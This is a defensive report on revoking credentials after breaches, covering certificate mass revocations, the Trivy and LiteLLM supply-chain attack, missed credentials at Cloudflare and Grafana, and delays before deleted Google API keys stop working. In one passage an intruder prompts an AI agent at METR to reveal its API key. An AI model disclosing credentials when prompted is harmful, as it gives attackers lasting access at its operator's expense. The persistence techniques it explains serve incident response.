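A certificate authority can revoke a certificate without the owner's agreement. If it finds that it issued a certificate improperly, industry rules require it to revoke the certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the problem. Two large cases, neither involving stolen keys, show what happens when an authority has to revoke many certificates at once.

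| | Let's Encrypt, 2020 | DigiCert, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificates affected | 3,048,289 | 83,267 |
| Deadline | March 5, five days after discovery | 24 hours |
| Revoked by the deadline | 56% | None |
| All revoked or expired | May 29 | August 3, within five days |

Let's Encrypt found a bug in the software that checks whether a domain's owner has forbidden it to issue certificates. Its *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) reports that customers replaced more than 1.7 million affected certificates in less than 48 hours, partly because of automation. Let's Encrypt also revoked 445 certificates that it considered the highest priority, because the domains' current settings prohibited them, but left more than a million others in place.

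The incident report *Let's Encrypt*, filed by jaas on Mozilla's bug tracker, explains why Let's Encrypt did not revoke all the certificates by the deadline. Websites were still using most of the remaining ones. Let's Encrypt feared that visitors who met an error would turn off revocation checks permanently or get used to ignoring security warnings. It had asked for an exemption from the deadline, but Mozilla replied that it grants none and that the certificate authority must decide whether obeying the rule would do more harm than breaking it. Let's Encrypt then checked twice a week for certificates that customers had replaced, and revoked those. It also knew that any others would expire within 90 days, the longest its certificates lasted.

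DigiCert's fault was even smaller. According to DigiCert (2024), part of its system for confirming that a customer controlled a domain left out an underscore. The chance that this had caused a wrong approval was practically zero, but the rules still required DigiCert to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours.

According to the incident report *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024) and later comments on it, about 20 hours passed between DigiCert's first public report and its notices to customers. This was partly because only one team, which was not readily available, had access to the data needed to list the affected certificates. Some customers thought the email notice was phishing, and others said they never received it. Most customers could not replace their certificates within a day, including some that used automation. One customer, Alegeus Technologies, obtained a temporary court order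 against revocation before DigiCert could respond.

DigiCert allowed up to five days. DigiCert (2024) said on its status page that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting important services. After it made one exception, many other customers asked for the same. Staff could not sort the urgent cases from the rest, so DigiCert delayed revocation for everyone who had not confirmed that their replacements were ready.

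Customers did better than the zero in the table suggests. In *Third Parties and Certificate Revocations*, Calvano (2024) tested 13,823 website addresses that had used the affected certificates. By the end of the original deadline day, 78.5% had a new certificate or had switched to an unaffected one. Another 12.6% had certificates dated from July 31 to August 3. (Calvano's text gives 5.3% for the extension period, which appears to leave out July 31.) After the final deadline, 8.2% were still using a revoked certificate.

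So about nine in ten of these addresses had a valid certificate within five days. Three weeks after Heartbleed, owners had reissued only about a quarter of the vulnerable certificates. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because automation had improved over the decade and DigiCert contacted its customers directly. But a fixed date after which their sites would show errors probably gave owners a much stronger reason to act than a general security warning did.

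One commenter on DigiCert's report argued that it should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline and left no time for a court order. It might also have broken many sites, since Calvano found that 1.24 million websites loaded something from an address with an affected certificate. That risk seems too great for a procedural fault, but the case for revoking first would have been much stronger if a thief had held the private keys.

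Both authorities concluded that manual replacement was too slow. After its 2020 incident, Let's Encrypt planned a protocol that would warn customers' software of a coming revocation so the software could fetch a new certificate automatically. DigiCert promised in 2024 to support such a protocol, called ARI, though Google's Chrome team noted that few authorities or customers had adopted it. Mozilla updated its rules in March 2025 to press authorities to revoke certificates on time and prepare for high volumes of revocations, according to Feisty Duck (2025).

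### Shorter lifetimes

The industry is also making revocation less important by shortening certificate lifetimes. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, reduces the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. No member voted against it, although five certificate authorities abstained.

The forum's main security argument is that browsers enforce expiry dates far more reliably than revocations. The date is part of the certificate, so a browser needs only a correct clock to check it. A thief can't block the check, and the certificate expires even if nobody notices the theft. The forum also admits that certificate authorities do not consistently revoke certificates on time, even when they know exactly which ones they must revoke.

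The table combines the limits in DigiCert's timetable with the shorter lifetimes in Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). The last column assumes that a thief takes the key at a random point in the certificate's life and that nobody revokes the certificate, so on average half the lifetime remains.

| Lifetime | Where it applies | Average time left for the thief |
|---|---|---|
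| 398 days | Industry maximum until March 14, 2026 | 199 days |
| 200 days | Industry maximum from March 15, 2026 | 100 days |
| 100 days | Industry maximum from March 15, 2027 | 50 days |
| 64 days | Let's Encrypt's default from February 10, 2027 | 32 days |
| 47 days | Industry maximum from March 15, 2029 | 23.5 days |
| 6 days | Let's Encrypt's shortest option | 3 days |

Let's Encrypt certificates currently last 90 days by default. In *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025), Let's Encrypt said it would cut this to 45 days by 2028, ahead of the industry deadline.

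Expiry is only a partial substitute for revocation. Even 23 days is a long time for a thief to be able to impersonate a bank. Expiry also doesn't help if the owner renews with the same private key, which was common before Heartbleed, or if the intruder is still on the server and can copy the new key. But frequent renewal should make emergencies easier to handle. An owner who has to replace certificates every few weeks will almost certainly automate the job, and can then use the same system after a theft.

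### What applies to API keys and agents

An AI developer can revoke all the API keys it issues without waiting for its customers, just as DigiCert could with its certificates. It should therefore be able to disable far more than the 44% of keys that stopped working after Demir and colleagues warned their owners. Like DigiCert, it should also expect that staff won't be able to list the affected keys quickly, that some customers will miss the notice, and that many will ask for more time. If it decides in advance who qualifies for a delay, it at least won't have to do so during the emergency.

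An AI developer that holds keys to other companies' services is in the same position as a website owner after Heartbleed. Unless the issuer intervenes, the developer's own staff have to revoke the keys. They may be slower at weekends, and may stop once the replacement key works without revoking the old one.

Unenforced revocation checks are a smaller problem for ordinary API keys, which the issuer's own servers check. An agent's token that other services verify themselves is more like a certificate. Those services may accept the token after it has been revoked, just as a browser with an out-of-date revocation list may accept a revoked certificate.

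Some problems with replacing certificates have no close equivalent for API keys. A new API key is normally a new secret, so a team is unlikely to reissue the old one by mistake. A program whose key has stopped working gets an error, so the developer doesn't have to worry about teaching the public to ignore warnings, as Let's Encrypt did.

API keys are more dangerous in other ways. A thief with a website's private key has to intercept someone's traffic to use it, whereas a stolen API key often works from any computer. Web certificates always expire, while many API keys have no expiry date.

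## Finding every credential the intruder may hold

DigiCert struggled in 2024 to list the certificates it had to revoke, even though it had issued them all itself. A company recovering from a break-in has a harder task, because its credentials come from many services and it has to work out which ones the intruder could have copied. If it misses one that still works, the intruder may be able to get back in and steal more.

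### Why one missed credential matters

If an intruder could have copied 200 credentials, and the company revokes each one independently with probability *p*, the probability that it revokes all 200 is *p*²⁰⁰.

| Chance of revoking each credential | Average number still working | Chance that all 200 stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
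| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

For a 95% chance of revoking them all, the company could afford to miss only about one credential in 3,900.

Treating failures as independent is a simplification, since they probably cluster here too. Suppose the 200 credentials sit on 20 systems, ten on each, and the company has a 1% chance of forgetting each system. It still revokes 99% of credentials on average, but its chance of revoking all 200 rises from 13% to 82% (0.99²⁰). When it fails, the intruder keeps ten credentials instead of one or two.

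Some credentials are also much easier to miss than others. If a company has a 99.99% chance of revoking each of 199 well-documented keys but only a 50% chance of remembering an old test account, its chance of revoking all 200 credentials is about 49%. Perfecting the process for the 199 keys would raise that only to 50%.

The calculation gives the chance that at least one credential survives, not the chance of serious harm, which depends on what the surviving credential gives access to.

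### How Trivy's intruder came back

The best-documented example is the 2026 attack on the security scanner Trivy, which led to LiteLLM's first compromise. Companies run Trivy in their build pipelines, where it can often read the pipeline's credentials, so an intruder who controls Trivy's releases can steal them from many users at once.

The attack began with a mistake in the settings of Trivy's GitHub pipeline, which let an automated job run with access to the project's secrets when an outsider proposed a change to the code. The intruder obtained the access token of aqua-bot, a service account (an account for programs instead of people) belonging to Trivy's maker, Aqua Security. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) dates the theft to February 27. At least 33 automated jobs across Aqua's projects used that token, according to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*.

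On March 1 the intruder made Trivy's code repository private, deleted several releases and published a malicious extension for a code editor (*When the Security Scanner Becomes the Weapon*, 2026). Aqua Security disclosed the incident and rotated credentials, but it admits in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and that the intruder kept access through credentials that still worked.

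On March 19, the attacker used that access to tamper with trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines. At about 17:43 UTC, they redirected 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code, which then ran in pipelines that requested those versions. They also used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The malicious code searched the pipeline's memory or more than 50 file locations for credentials and then ran the normal scan, so the job appeared to have worked.

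Aqua reports that it contained the attack by about 20:38. But GitHub's public vulnerability advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), shows that the malicious trivy-action stayed available until about 05:40 the next morning.

On March 22 the attacker returned again and published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software, using separately stolen credentials. These versions stayed up for about ten hours. That evening the attacker also made internal Aqua repositories public. CloudSEK reports that on the same day a service account nobody had considered compromised touched 43 repositories "in another organization". This was probably the same event as the exposure of Aqua's repositories, in which case the other organisation was a separate GitHub account that also belonged to Aqua.

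Aqua had therefore failed twice in three weeks to remove the intruder. Its final clean-up was broader. The project's closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026), announced a full reset that invalidated every previously issued credential, and admitted that the first response had been inefficient.

One protection that the Trivy team added after the first break-in did work. In early March, the team turned on a GitHub feature that prevents changes to published releases. According to GitHub, this protected Trivy version 0.69.3 and the newest version of trivy-action, so users had safe versions to return to.

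### The consequences for LiteLLM

On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. A second soon followed, and both stayed available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code in the first version ran only if a program loaded the relevant part of LiteLLM, while the code in the second ran whenever Python started. A bug made the second version launch copies of itself until it crashed a machine, which helped researchers discover it.

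LiteLLM's pipeline kept credentials for publishing to three places in its shared settings, where the Trivy step could read all of them. CloudSEK found evidence of misuse only for the PyPI credential. LiteLLM still had to treat the other two as stolen, and it paused all releases until March 30 while it checked the rest of its publishing system.

LiteLLM wrote in March that it believed its compromise came from Trivy, while GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) states this as fact. CloudSEK accepts the connection but points out that nobody has published the pipeline job that ran the malicious scanner, or the login record that would show which stolen token the attacker used. Even without those records, the link is very likely, because LiteLLM ran Trivy and the malicious packages appeared less than five days after the malicious scanner.

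### Why the order matters

A company can revoke every credential on its original list and still leave the intruder with access. Suppose an intruder has stolen a cloud key (A) and a pipeline token that can run jobs. The table compares two ways to respond.

| Step | Replace first | Block first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team creates cloud key B and stores it in the pipeline. | The team disables the token and stops all pipeline jobs. |
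| 2 | The intruder runs a job that copies key B. | The intruder tries to run a job and fails. |
| 3 | The team revokes key A and the token. | The team revokes key A. |
| 4 | The team closes the incident. | The team creates key B and restarts the pipeline. |
| Result | The intruder has a working cloud key. | The intruder has no working credential. |

In the "replace first" case, everything the intruder originally stole has stopped working. A check of the old credentials would find nothing wrong, because key B was never on the list.

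This may have happened at Trivy, but nobody has shown that it did. GitHub's advisory, which seems to come from the Trivy team because it mentions "our audit log", describes the March 1 rotation as not "atomic", meaning the team did not revoke everything at once. The rotation took a few days. According to the advisory, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy new secrets during that time, which could have allowed the March 19 attack. Microsoft (2026) writes only that the attackers used access from an earlier incident that was "not fully remediated".

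CloudSEK reads Aqua's chronology as showing that the intruder continued through another user's account and token after March 1, and that the same token reappeared on March 19. It estimates that one automation token stayed usable for about 20 days after the rotation, but calls this its own reconstruction. It also uses the vulnerability record to explain why the rotation failed, although the record describes only what the attacker could have done.

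If CloudSEK is right about the token, the simpler explanation is that Aqua missed a credential and the intruder didn't need to copy new ones. The order problem may have mattered more between March 19 and March 22. Aqua reports that on March 19 the attacker tried to use aqua-bot to run jobs that would steal more of Trivy's credentials, including those for Docker Hub. Aqua had not confirmed that these jobs succeeded, but three days later the attacker was publishing on Docker Hub with stolen credentials.

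Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking all credentials at once, before issuing any replacements. This avoids the period in a routine rotation when the old and new keys both work, which would give the intruder time to copy the new key.

### The stolen archive

TeamPCP, the group named in the malware as its creator, collected credentials from hundreds of thousands of pipelines, by one count. Two security companies described what it had taken in August 2026, nearly five months after the attack. Cardiet reports that CloudSEK counted about 434,000 pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations, while Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files in a 153 GB archive. These numbers are so close that the companies were probably counting the same files.

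Hudson Rock could link only 118,829 of the files (27%) to a company, from 2,488 corporate domains. It said many other files contained highly sensitive secrets but nothing that clearly identified the owner. Nobody can warn those owners, so an organisation missing from the security companies' lookup tools may still have lost credentials and has to check its own pipeline records for the malicious versions.

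The archive also suggests that a list of 200 credentials is realistic. CloudSEK counted 8,844 secrets in a sample of 35 organisations for which it had strong evidence, an average of about 250 each. It warns that the secrets were not necessarily unique or stolen, and the sample may not be typical.

Companies that looked only for the malicious LiteLLM packages would have missed most of the exposure. According to Cardiet, the security company SOCRadar examined timestamps for 2,188 organisations and found that 95% of the records showed collection before those packages appeared. The earliest record dated from March 19, about 20 minutes after the attack on Trivy began.

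TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the malware's targets included keys to AI providers' services, cloud keys and tokens for publishing software. It is unclear how many people now have these credentials. Hudson Rock's Alon Gal said the archive was not circulating widely, but the researcher Kevin Beaumont said terabytes of credentials were circulating online. SOCRadar saw a broker offering a large bundle for sale on Telegram.

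*Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Australian police arrested two men in August over the attacks, which allegedly yielded more than 500,000 credentials. The arrests can't stop anyone else who has copies of those credentials from using the ones that still work.

Beaumont's test involved credentials from this archive. He described it on August 12, more than four months after the thefts. There is no public explanation of whether the organisation had missed the keys that still worked or replaced them without revoking the old ones.

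### Cloudflare and Grafana

Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, is a security-conscious company that, like Aqua, missed a credential. It did so in 2023 after intruders broke into Okta, the company that managed Cloudflare's staff logins. That October, Cloudflare wrote that its response team had identified "the complete scope of compromise" and contained the incident.

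Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare missed one token and three service accounts out of thousands of leaked credentials. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, Cloudflare had dealt with at least 99.8% of them. It missed all four because staff wrongly believed nobody used them. But revoking an unused credential breaks nothing, so that belief should have made revocation easier.

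On November 14, almost four weeks after the Okta compromise, the intruder began testing what the stolen credentials could open. By the next day they had reached Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker, where they read tickets about replacing secrets and the response to the Okta incident. Responders should therefore keep their list and plans where the intruder can't read them.

On November 16 the intruder used one of the service accounts to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's. The intruder later installed a remote-control program on the server. When Cloudflare received an alert on November 23, it disabled the service account within 35 minutes and the fake employee account 48 minutes later. The intruder's last known activity came about 17 hours after that, shortly before staff removed the remote-control program. Revoking the four missed credentials in October would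 have prevented all this, but by late November Cloudflare also had to remove the account and the program that the intruder had added.

Cloudflare found no effect on customers' data or systems. One of the missed accounts gave access only to an isolated cloud environment with no sensitive data, and the intruder failed to get into several other systems.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had a similar failure in May 2026. On May 11, the TanStack attack, which also affected OpenAI, leaked credentials from Grafana's build pipeline. Grafana tried to rotate them all, but its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says, "We missed one", and explains that the available data had led the company to believe the rotation was complete.

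An attacker first used the missed credential on May 14, then copied all of Grafana's code repositories and demanded a ransom. The security team learned of the demand on May 16, about two days after the first malicious change. Grafana refused to pay and found no evidence that the attacker had accessed customers' production systems.

According to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update*, staff had tested revocation more directly after an earlier incident, using manual checks and TruffleHog to verify that the credentials no longer worked. Such a test can catch an unfinished revocation, but it can't find a credential missing from the list.

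When a company admits that it missed a credential, it is usually because an intruder used it, so these cases show how revocation fails but not how often. Aqua, Cloudflare and Grafana don't develop frontier AI models, but AI developers use similar build pipelines and outside services.

### Drawing up the list

The list should include everything the intruder could have reached, whether or not there is evidence that they used it. A responder can build it in stages:

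1. List every machine, account and automated job that the intruder may have controlled, starting from the earliest possible date of the break-in.
2. Add every credential that those machines, accounts and jobs could read.
3. Add whatever those credentials open, including any further credentials stored there, and repeat until the list stops growing.
4. Add the accounts, tokens and programs that someone could have created with any of these credentials since the break-in.

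For the Trivy attack, the starting date would be February 27. A team that started from March 19 could have missed access the intruder had gained weeks earlier.

In a company where most systems share credentials, the list of possibly stolen credentials may grow to include almost all of them. Keeping systems separate makes the list shorter. Aqua Security reports that its commercial product shared no code repositories, pipelines, secrets or signing systems with the open-source project, and that it found no sign that the attack had affected the product.

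Kudelski Security was more precise when it investigated the Trivy attack, simulating the malware's run to see exactly which credentials it could collect. These were two pairs of Amazon cloud keys, several tokens for pipeline services, and all the secrets in the job's settings. The malware had not obtained any SSH keys, which administrators use to log in to servers. Kudelski argued that this list made a "FOMO-driven mass rotation" unnecessary.

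Its method is still based on what the intruder could reach. It works when the responder has the malware and can reproduce the environment accurately, but it works less well against a person who explores a network by hand. It also covers only the initial theft. Kudelski's cloud keys had broad permissions, so the company searched the account's logs in all 29 Amazon regions to find out what the attackers did next. Someone had tested keys at 02:05 on March 20, about eight hours after the malicious release, and someone else began mapping the whole cloud account that evening.

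Responders can use logs to add to the list of credentials an intruder may hold. A lack of logged use is a poor reason to take a credential off the list, because an intruder can copy it and wait before using it, as the one at Cloudflare did for almost four weeks.

The list also has to cover accounts at other organisations. Trivy's Docker Hub credentials were for a service that Aqua did not run. At Cloudflare, two of the missed credentials belonged to outside software products with access to its internal systems. A search of Cloudflare's staff accounts would not have found either.

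An AI developer also needs to know who else holds keys to its models. *SEC536*, from the security training organisation SANS, describes a break-in involving METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The intruder prompted an AI agent to reveal its API key for a model developer's service, added an SSH key to keep access, and used the service for three weeks. The developer had given METR free access with no spending limit, and METR's own heavy use made the theft harder to notice.

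METR eventually revoked the affected researcher's access, shut down the machine, rotated the credentials on it and contacted the AI company. The company could have revoked the API key itself, but only METR could remove the SSH key from its machine.

### Revoking everything at once

Revoking every credential at the same time would solve the problem of what order to revoke them in, but it would also stop every program that depends on them. Companies can avoid some of this disruption by first blocking the routes through which the intruder could read or create credentials, then replacing the credentials while those routes stay closed.

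In its second response, Grafana declared an incident at 17:39 on May 16 and had suspended all the applications connected to its GitHub account by 21:10, about three and a half hours later. It did not finish rotating or suspending the credentials that the intruder might have reached until 23:23 the next day.

Grafana froze all non-critical changes to its code and systems on May 18 and began lifting the freeze on May 26, one repository at a time. Its engineers also had to check 1,200 repositories for tampering and review 280 GitHub applications. Most of this work came from the investigation and new security measures, so revocation alone does not account for the week of frozen development. Grafana might have avoided much of this disruption by suspending the applications on May 11.

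An organization can impose a broad block even when it has little evidence. After the Trivy attack, the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, disabled every pipeline component it had allowed on the basis of GitHub's verification of the creator, though only a small number of its projects used Trivy's component. The foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* warned that this might break builds and that projects would have to request approval for the components they needed. Broken builds are annoying, but they usually don't interrupt running services.

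Deciding whether to revoke a credential immediately is harder when a live service depends on it, such as the key an AI developer's servers use to load a model from storage. If revoking the key would cause an outage, the developer has to decide whether to leave it active until a replacement is ready.

The most urgent credentials to replace are those that can read or create others, such as administrator tokens and credentials for the secret store. While one of these still works, replacing the others may be useless. Replacing a key that opens only one database can more safely wait a few hours, if the database contains no other credentials and the developer can limit or monitor access to it.

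A simple calculation can help with the remaining cases. Suppose revoking a key immediately would cause a $500,000 outage, and misuse of the key would cost $20 million. Immediate revocation is cheaper if waiting would raise the chance of misuse by more than 2.5 percentage points (500,000 ÷ 20,000,000). These figures are invented, and a real developer could only guess at the probability. But attackers tested stolen cloud keys within hours of both the Trivy attack and LiteLLM's malicious release in October. A developer that knows an intruder has taken such a key should probably accept the outage instead of leaving the key active overnight.

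## Switching off an API key

Deleting an API key takes one click, but a large service may keep accepting the key for some time. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, found that Google accepted one deleted key for nearly 23 minutes. Sessions opened with the key may last even longer. Sometimes the issuer disables a leaked key before its owner notices the leak.

### From the click to the last server

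Suppose an AI developer deletes a stolen key to a large cloud service. The details vary between services, but the order usually goes through these stages:

1. The console, the web page on which customers manage their accounts, sends the order to a central record, which marks the key as deleted.
2. The console stops showing the key.
3. The service passes the change on to copies of the record in other regions.
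4. The servers that check incoming requests update their own copies.
5. The last server catches up and refuses the key.

The owner sees only the second stage. Until the fifth, the key works or fails depending on which server receives the request.

Engineers call this design eventual consistency because all the copies will agree in the end, but not immediately. Local copies make checks faster, since a request from Singapore doesn't have to wait for an answer from the United States. They also prevent a fault in the central record from locking out every customer.

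Delays at each stage add up. If regional copies refresh every ten minutes and servers refresh from them every five, a deletion can take 15 minutes to reach the last server. Refreshing both every 30 seconds would cut that to one minute, but the service would have to do 10 to 20 times as many refreshes. (These intervals are invented.)

The delay does little harm for most changes, such as activating a new key, but it lets a thief keep using a stolen key for a few minutes after the owner deletes it. A service could send deletions by a faster route than other changes, and Google already revokes some of its credentials much faster than others.

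### Google's 23 minutes

Leon, a researcher at the security company Aikido, ran ten trials over two days. Each time, he created a key, deleted it, and then used it to send three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The time from deletion to the last successful request ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of around 16. A spot check a few weeks later suggested that a temporary network fault did not cause the delay.

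The success rate did not fall steadily. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another.

Leon kept the request rate low to limit the load on Google's systems, and points out that a thief would have no reason to do so. Faster requests might have reached a slow server that his missed. Ten trials are also too few to establish a maximum time. If later deletions behave like these ten, each has about a one in eleven chance of taking longer than the longest trial. Leon recommends assuming that a deletion takes 30 minutes, which seems sensible, though some could take longer.

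In a second experiment, Leon ran five trials from rented machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and South-East Asia at the same time. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the United States succeeded, 60% from Europe and 32% from Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from the other two regions. Leon could not explain the pattern from outside Google, because a machine in Singapore does not necessarily reach Google's servers in Singapore.

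These differences make it hard for a responder to check that a deletion has taken effect. A refused request from the company's own office shows only that one server has registered the deletion, and a thief sending requests from elsewhere may reach another server that still accepts the key.

The delay depends on the type of credential. Leon's trials used keys with access to Google's Gemini models, but keys for Google's maps and its data-analysis service BigQuery behaved the same way. Google's other credentials stopped working much sooner. The last column below assumes that a thief sends 100 requests a second and that the service accepts all of them until the credential stops working.

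| Credential | Revocation window | Most requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Google's standard API key | Nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes | About 138,000 |
| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | 6,000 |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | 500 |
| Amazon cloud (AWS) key | About 4 seconds | 400 |

The AWS figure comes from earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, which Leon cites.

Google at first declined to change anything. According to Bitdefender, it classified the delay as intended and a fix as infeasible. On May 22, 2026, the day after Leon published his results, Google reopened the report and gave it priority P0. Enterprise DNA's *Google API keys active 23 minutes after deletion* (2026) describes this as the highest internal level but says Google had given no timeline for a fix. Google does not seem to have publicly announced one since.

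For Gemini, Google has instead been phasing out the slow type of key. Google's documentation says the Gemini service will reject all standard keys from September 2026 and accept only "auth keys", which are probably the newer keys that Leon timed at about a minute. The main reason was a different flaw. Companies had put standard keys on public web pages years earlier for harmless services such as maps, and Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) explains that some of those keys had silently gained access to Gemini. Because the phase-out covers only Gemini, standard keys for Google's other services would keep the long delay unless Google fixes it separately.

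The deletion message in Google's console is also misleading. It says that the key "can no longer be used to make API requests" while the deletion is still taking effect, and owners can't speed up the process or confirm that it has finished. They can watch a graph of requests by credential, which still shows successful requests made with the deleted key. Refused requests are less informative because Google groups those made with any deleted key under the label "UNKNOWN", so a responder can't tell whether they come from the thief or from a forgotten program using some other old key.

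Google's checklist for leaked keys adds to the delay because owners are supposed to create a new key, switch their programs to it, and disable the old key only once the new one works. This order avoids an outage, but revoking first is usually safer after a known theft.

### What a thief can do before the key stops working

Suppose a thief sends 100 requests a second during a 16-minute window, and Google accepts half of them:

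100 × 960 seconds × 0.5 = 48,000 requests.

This is half the upper limit of *r* × *W*, because some servers are already refusing the key.

For theft of computing time, early detection again matters more than fast revocation, because the charges added during the revocation delay may be modest compared with those already incurred. Truffle Security cites a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key. If those charges accrued at a constant rate, a 16-minute delay would have added about $460.

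Stealing data is different because it may take only a few requests. According to Leon, someone with a deleted key can copy cached conversations and files that the owner has uploaded to Gemini. The refusals hardly slow this down. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, a thief who sends 100 requests, which takes one second at the rate in the example, has a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds.

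Even AWS's four seconds can be too long if the key can create other credentials. Agavriloae showed that a deleted AWS key could create new ones in that time. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* adds that an intruder with the right permissions could, in theory, notice a defender's change and reverse it before it takes full effect. Responders should therefore check for new credentials again once the deletion has taken full effect, because a list made just before the deletion could already be out of date. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, a help page on access settings, tells customers to verify that a change has spread before they rely on it.

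### Sessions that survive the key

Deleting a key does not always end the access that someone obtained with it. TrustedSec's *So… You Found AWS Access Keys (Part 1)* distinguishes long-term AWS keys from temporary ones. A program can use a long-term key to get a temporary one. If a thief does this, the temporary key may keep working until it expires, even after the long-term key is deleted. When a program takes on an AWS role (a set of permissions), its temporary key lasts an hour by default and up to 12 hours if the owner allows it.

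Ending these sessions takes an extra step. On AWS, an administrator can add a rule to the role to block every session opened before a chosen time. Legitimate programs then have to open new sessions, which usually causes only a short interruption.

The chosen time matters, because the deleted key may still be able to open sessions for a few seconds:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The administrator deletes the key and refuses all sessions opened before this moment. |
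| 12:00:03 | The thief reaches a server that still accepts the key and opens a new session. |
| 12:00:04 | The last server refuses the key. |
| 12:10:00 | The thief's session still works, because it began after the cut-off. |

The administrator can close this gap by waiting until the key has stopped working everywhere and then setting a later cut-off. The rule also takes a few seconds to spread, because AWS distributes permission changes in the same gradual way.

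Disabling the account that the key belongs to is simpler but more disruptive. The hosting platform Railway disclosed a security incident on October 21, 2026, and told customers how to replace Google service account keys that might have leaked. According to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026), disabling the service account can stop access immediately but interrupts every program that uses it. Leon timed the deletion of service account keys, not the disabling of accounts, so "immediately" may mean a few seconds or more.

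Google also lets owners restore keys they have deleted. An intruder who still controls an administrator's account could presumably do the same, so a responder should cut off that account first.

### When the issuer acts first

Most owners of leaked keys don't revoke them, even after a warning. An issuer that learns about a leak can revoke the key without waiting for the owner, and a few services now report leaks to issuers automatically.

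GitHub runs the best-known of these systems. It searches public code for text in the format of known services' keys and forwards any matches to the companies that issued them. According to GitHub, Anthropic revokes the keys it receives this way and notifies their owners. The owner does not have to notice the leak, identify the key or decide what to do, but any program that relies on the key stops working without warning.

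KeyDrop, a project started by researcher Silas Cutler, does something similar for the rest of the web. By September 2025 it had seen 103 different OpenAI keys a total of 4,700 times, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*. KeyDrop automatically reports keys to OpenAI, Google and Stripe. Amazon, Microsoft, GitLab and PayPal had no automated channel and required an email or a web form, which is impractical for thousands of keys.

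| Issuer | How it learns of leaked keys | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automatic reports from GitHub | Revokes the key and notifies the owner |
| OpenAI | Reports from KeyDrop; a web form that accepts anonymous reports | Consumer Reports does not say |
| Google (Gemini) | Its own detection; reports from KeyDrop | Quickly blocks leaked auth keys, according to its documentation |
| Amazon (AWS) | Automatic reports from GitHub; emails from researchers | Restricts the key and notifies the owner |

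None of these descriptions includes a success rate, and some keys clearly aren't revoked, such as the OpenAI and Gemini keys that still worked after Shai-Hulud 2.0.

Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* gives the best evidence that automatic reports help. The company looked for working credentials on GitLab and Bitbucket, two smaller code-hosting sites, and checked six months later which still worked. AWS keys leaked on GitHub were roughly four times as likely to be revoked as those on the other two sites. GitLab has a scanner but leaves it off by default, and Bitbucket offers none for cloud-hosted code. The sites also attract different users, who may differ in how carefully they respond, so the scanning program may not explain the whole difference.

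*Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac.me) reports an earlier test that fits this finding. A researcher published one AWS key on GitLab and waited a week. GitLab sent no warning, and AWS did not restrict the key.

Leaks on the smaller sites also attract fewer thieves. Truffle Security put a decoy AWS key, which served only to report attempts to use it, on each of the three sites. Within an hour, others had tried the GitHub key 43 times and the GitLab key twice. Nobody tried the Bitbucket key in 48 hours. A key leaked on Bitbucket is therefore less likely to be revoked automatically or stolen immediately, though three keys are too few for a reliable comparison.

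Owners can automate revocation themselves. Truffle Security set up a GitHub job that scanned each new piece of code and revoked any working GitHub token in it. In a demonstration, the token stopped working 12 seconds after publication. Truffle Security says this was faster than any scanner that tried its test keys, but faster ones exist. A guest on The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024) described receiving requests from GitGuardian seconds after publishing an AWS key on GitHub. GitGuardian warns owners, but a thief could presumably build an equally fast scanner.

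*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, September 2026) proposed an "Open Revocable Key Standard" under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". The sixty seconds start when the leak is discovered, so the standard would not shorten the months for which many keys go unnoticed. Because a key need only be "dying" by the deadline, one like Google's standard keys could comply and still work for another 20 minutes.

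### Amazon's partial lock and the 75-key experiment

Amazon restricts leaked AWS keys instead of revoking them. It attaches a "quarantine" policy that blocks actions such as creating more keys, changing users' permissions and starting new machines. The key itself stays valid, according to the company Everywan. An AWS spokesperson told Consumer Reports that the aim is to reduce the risk without disrupting customers' systems.

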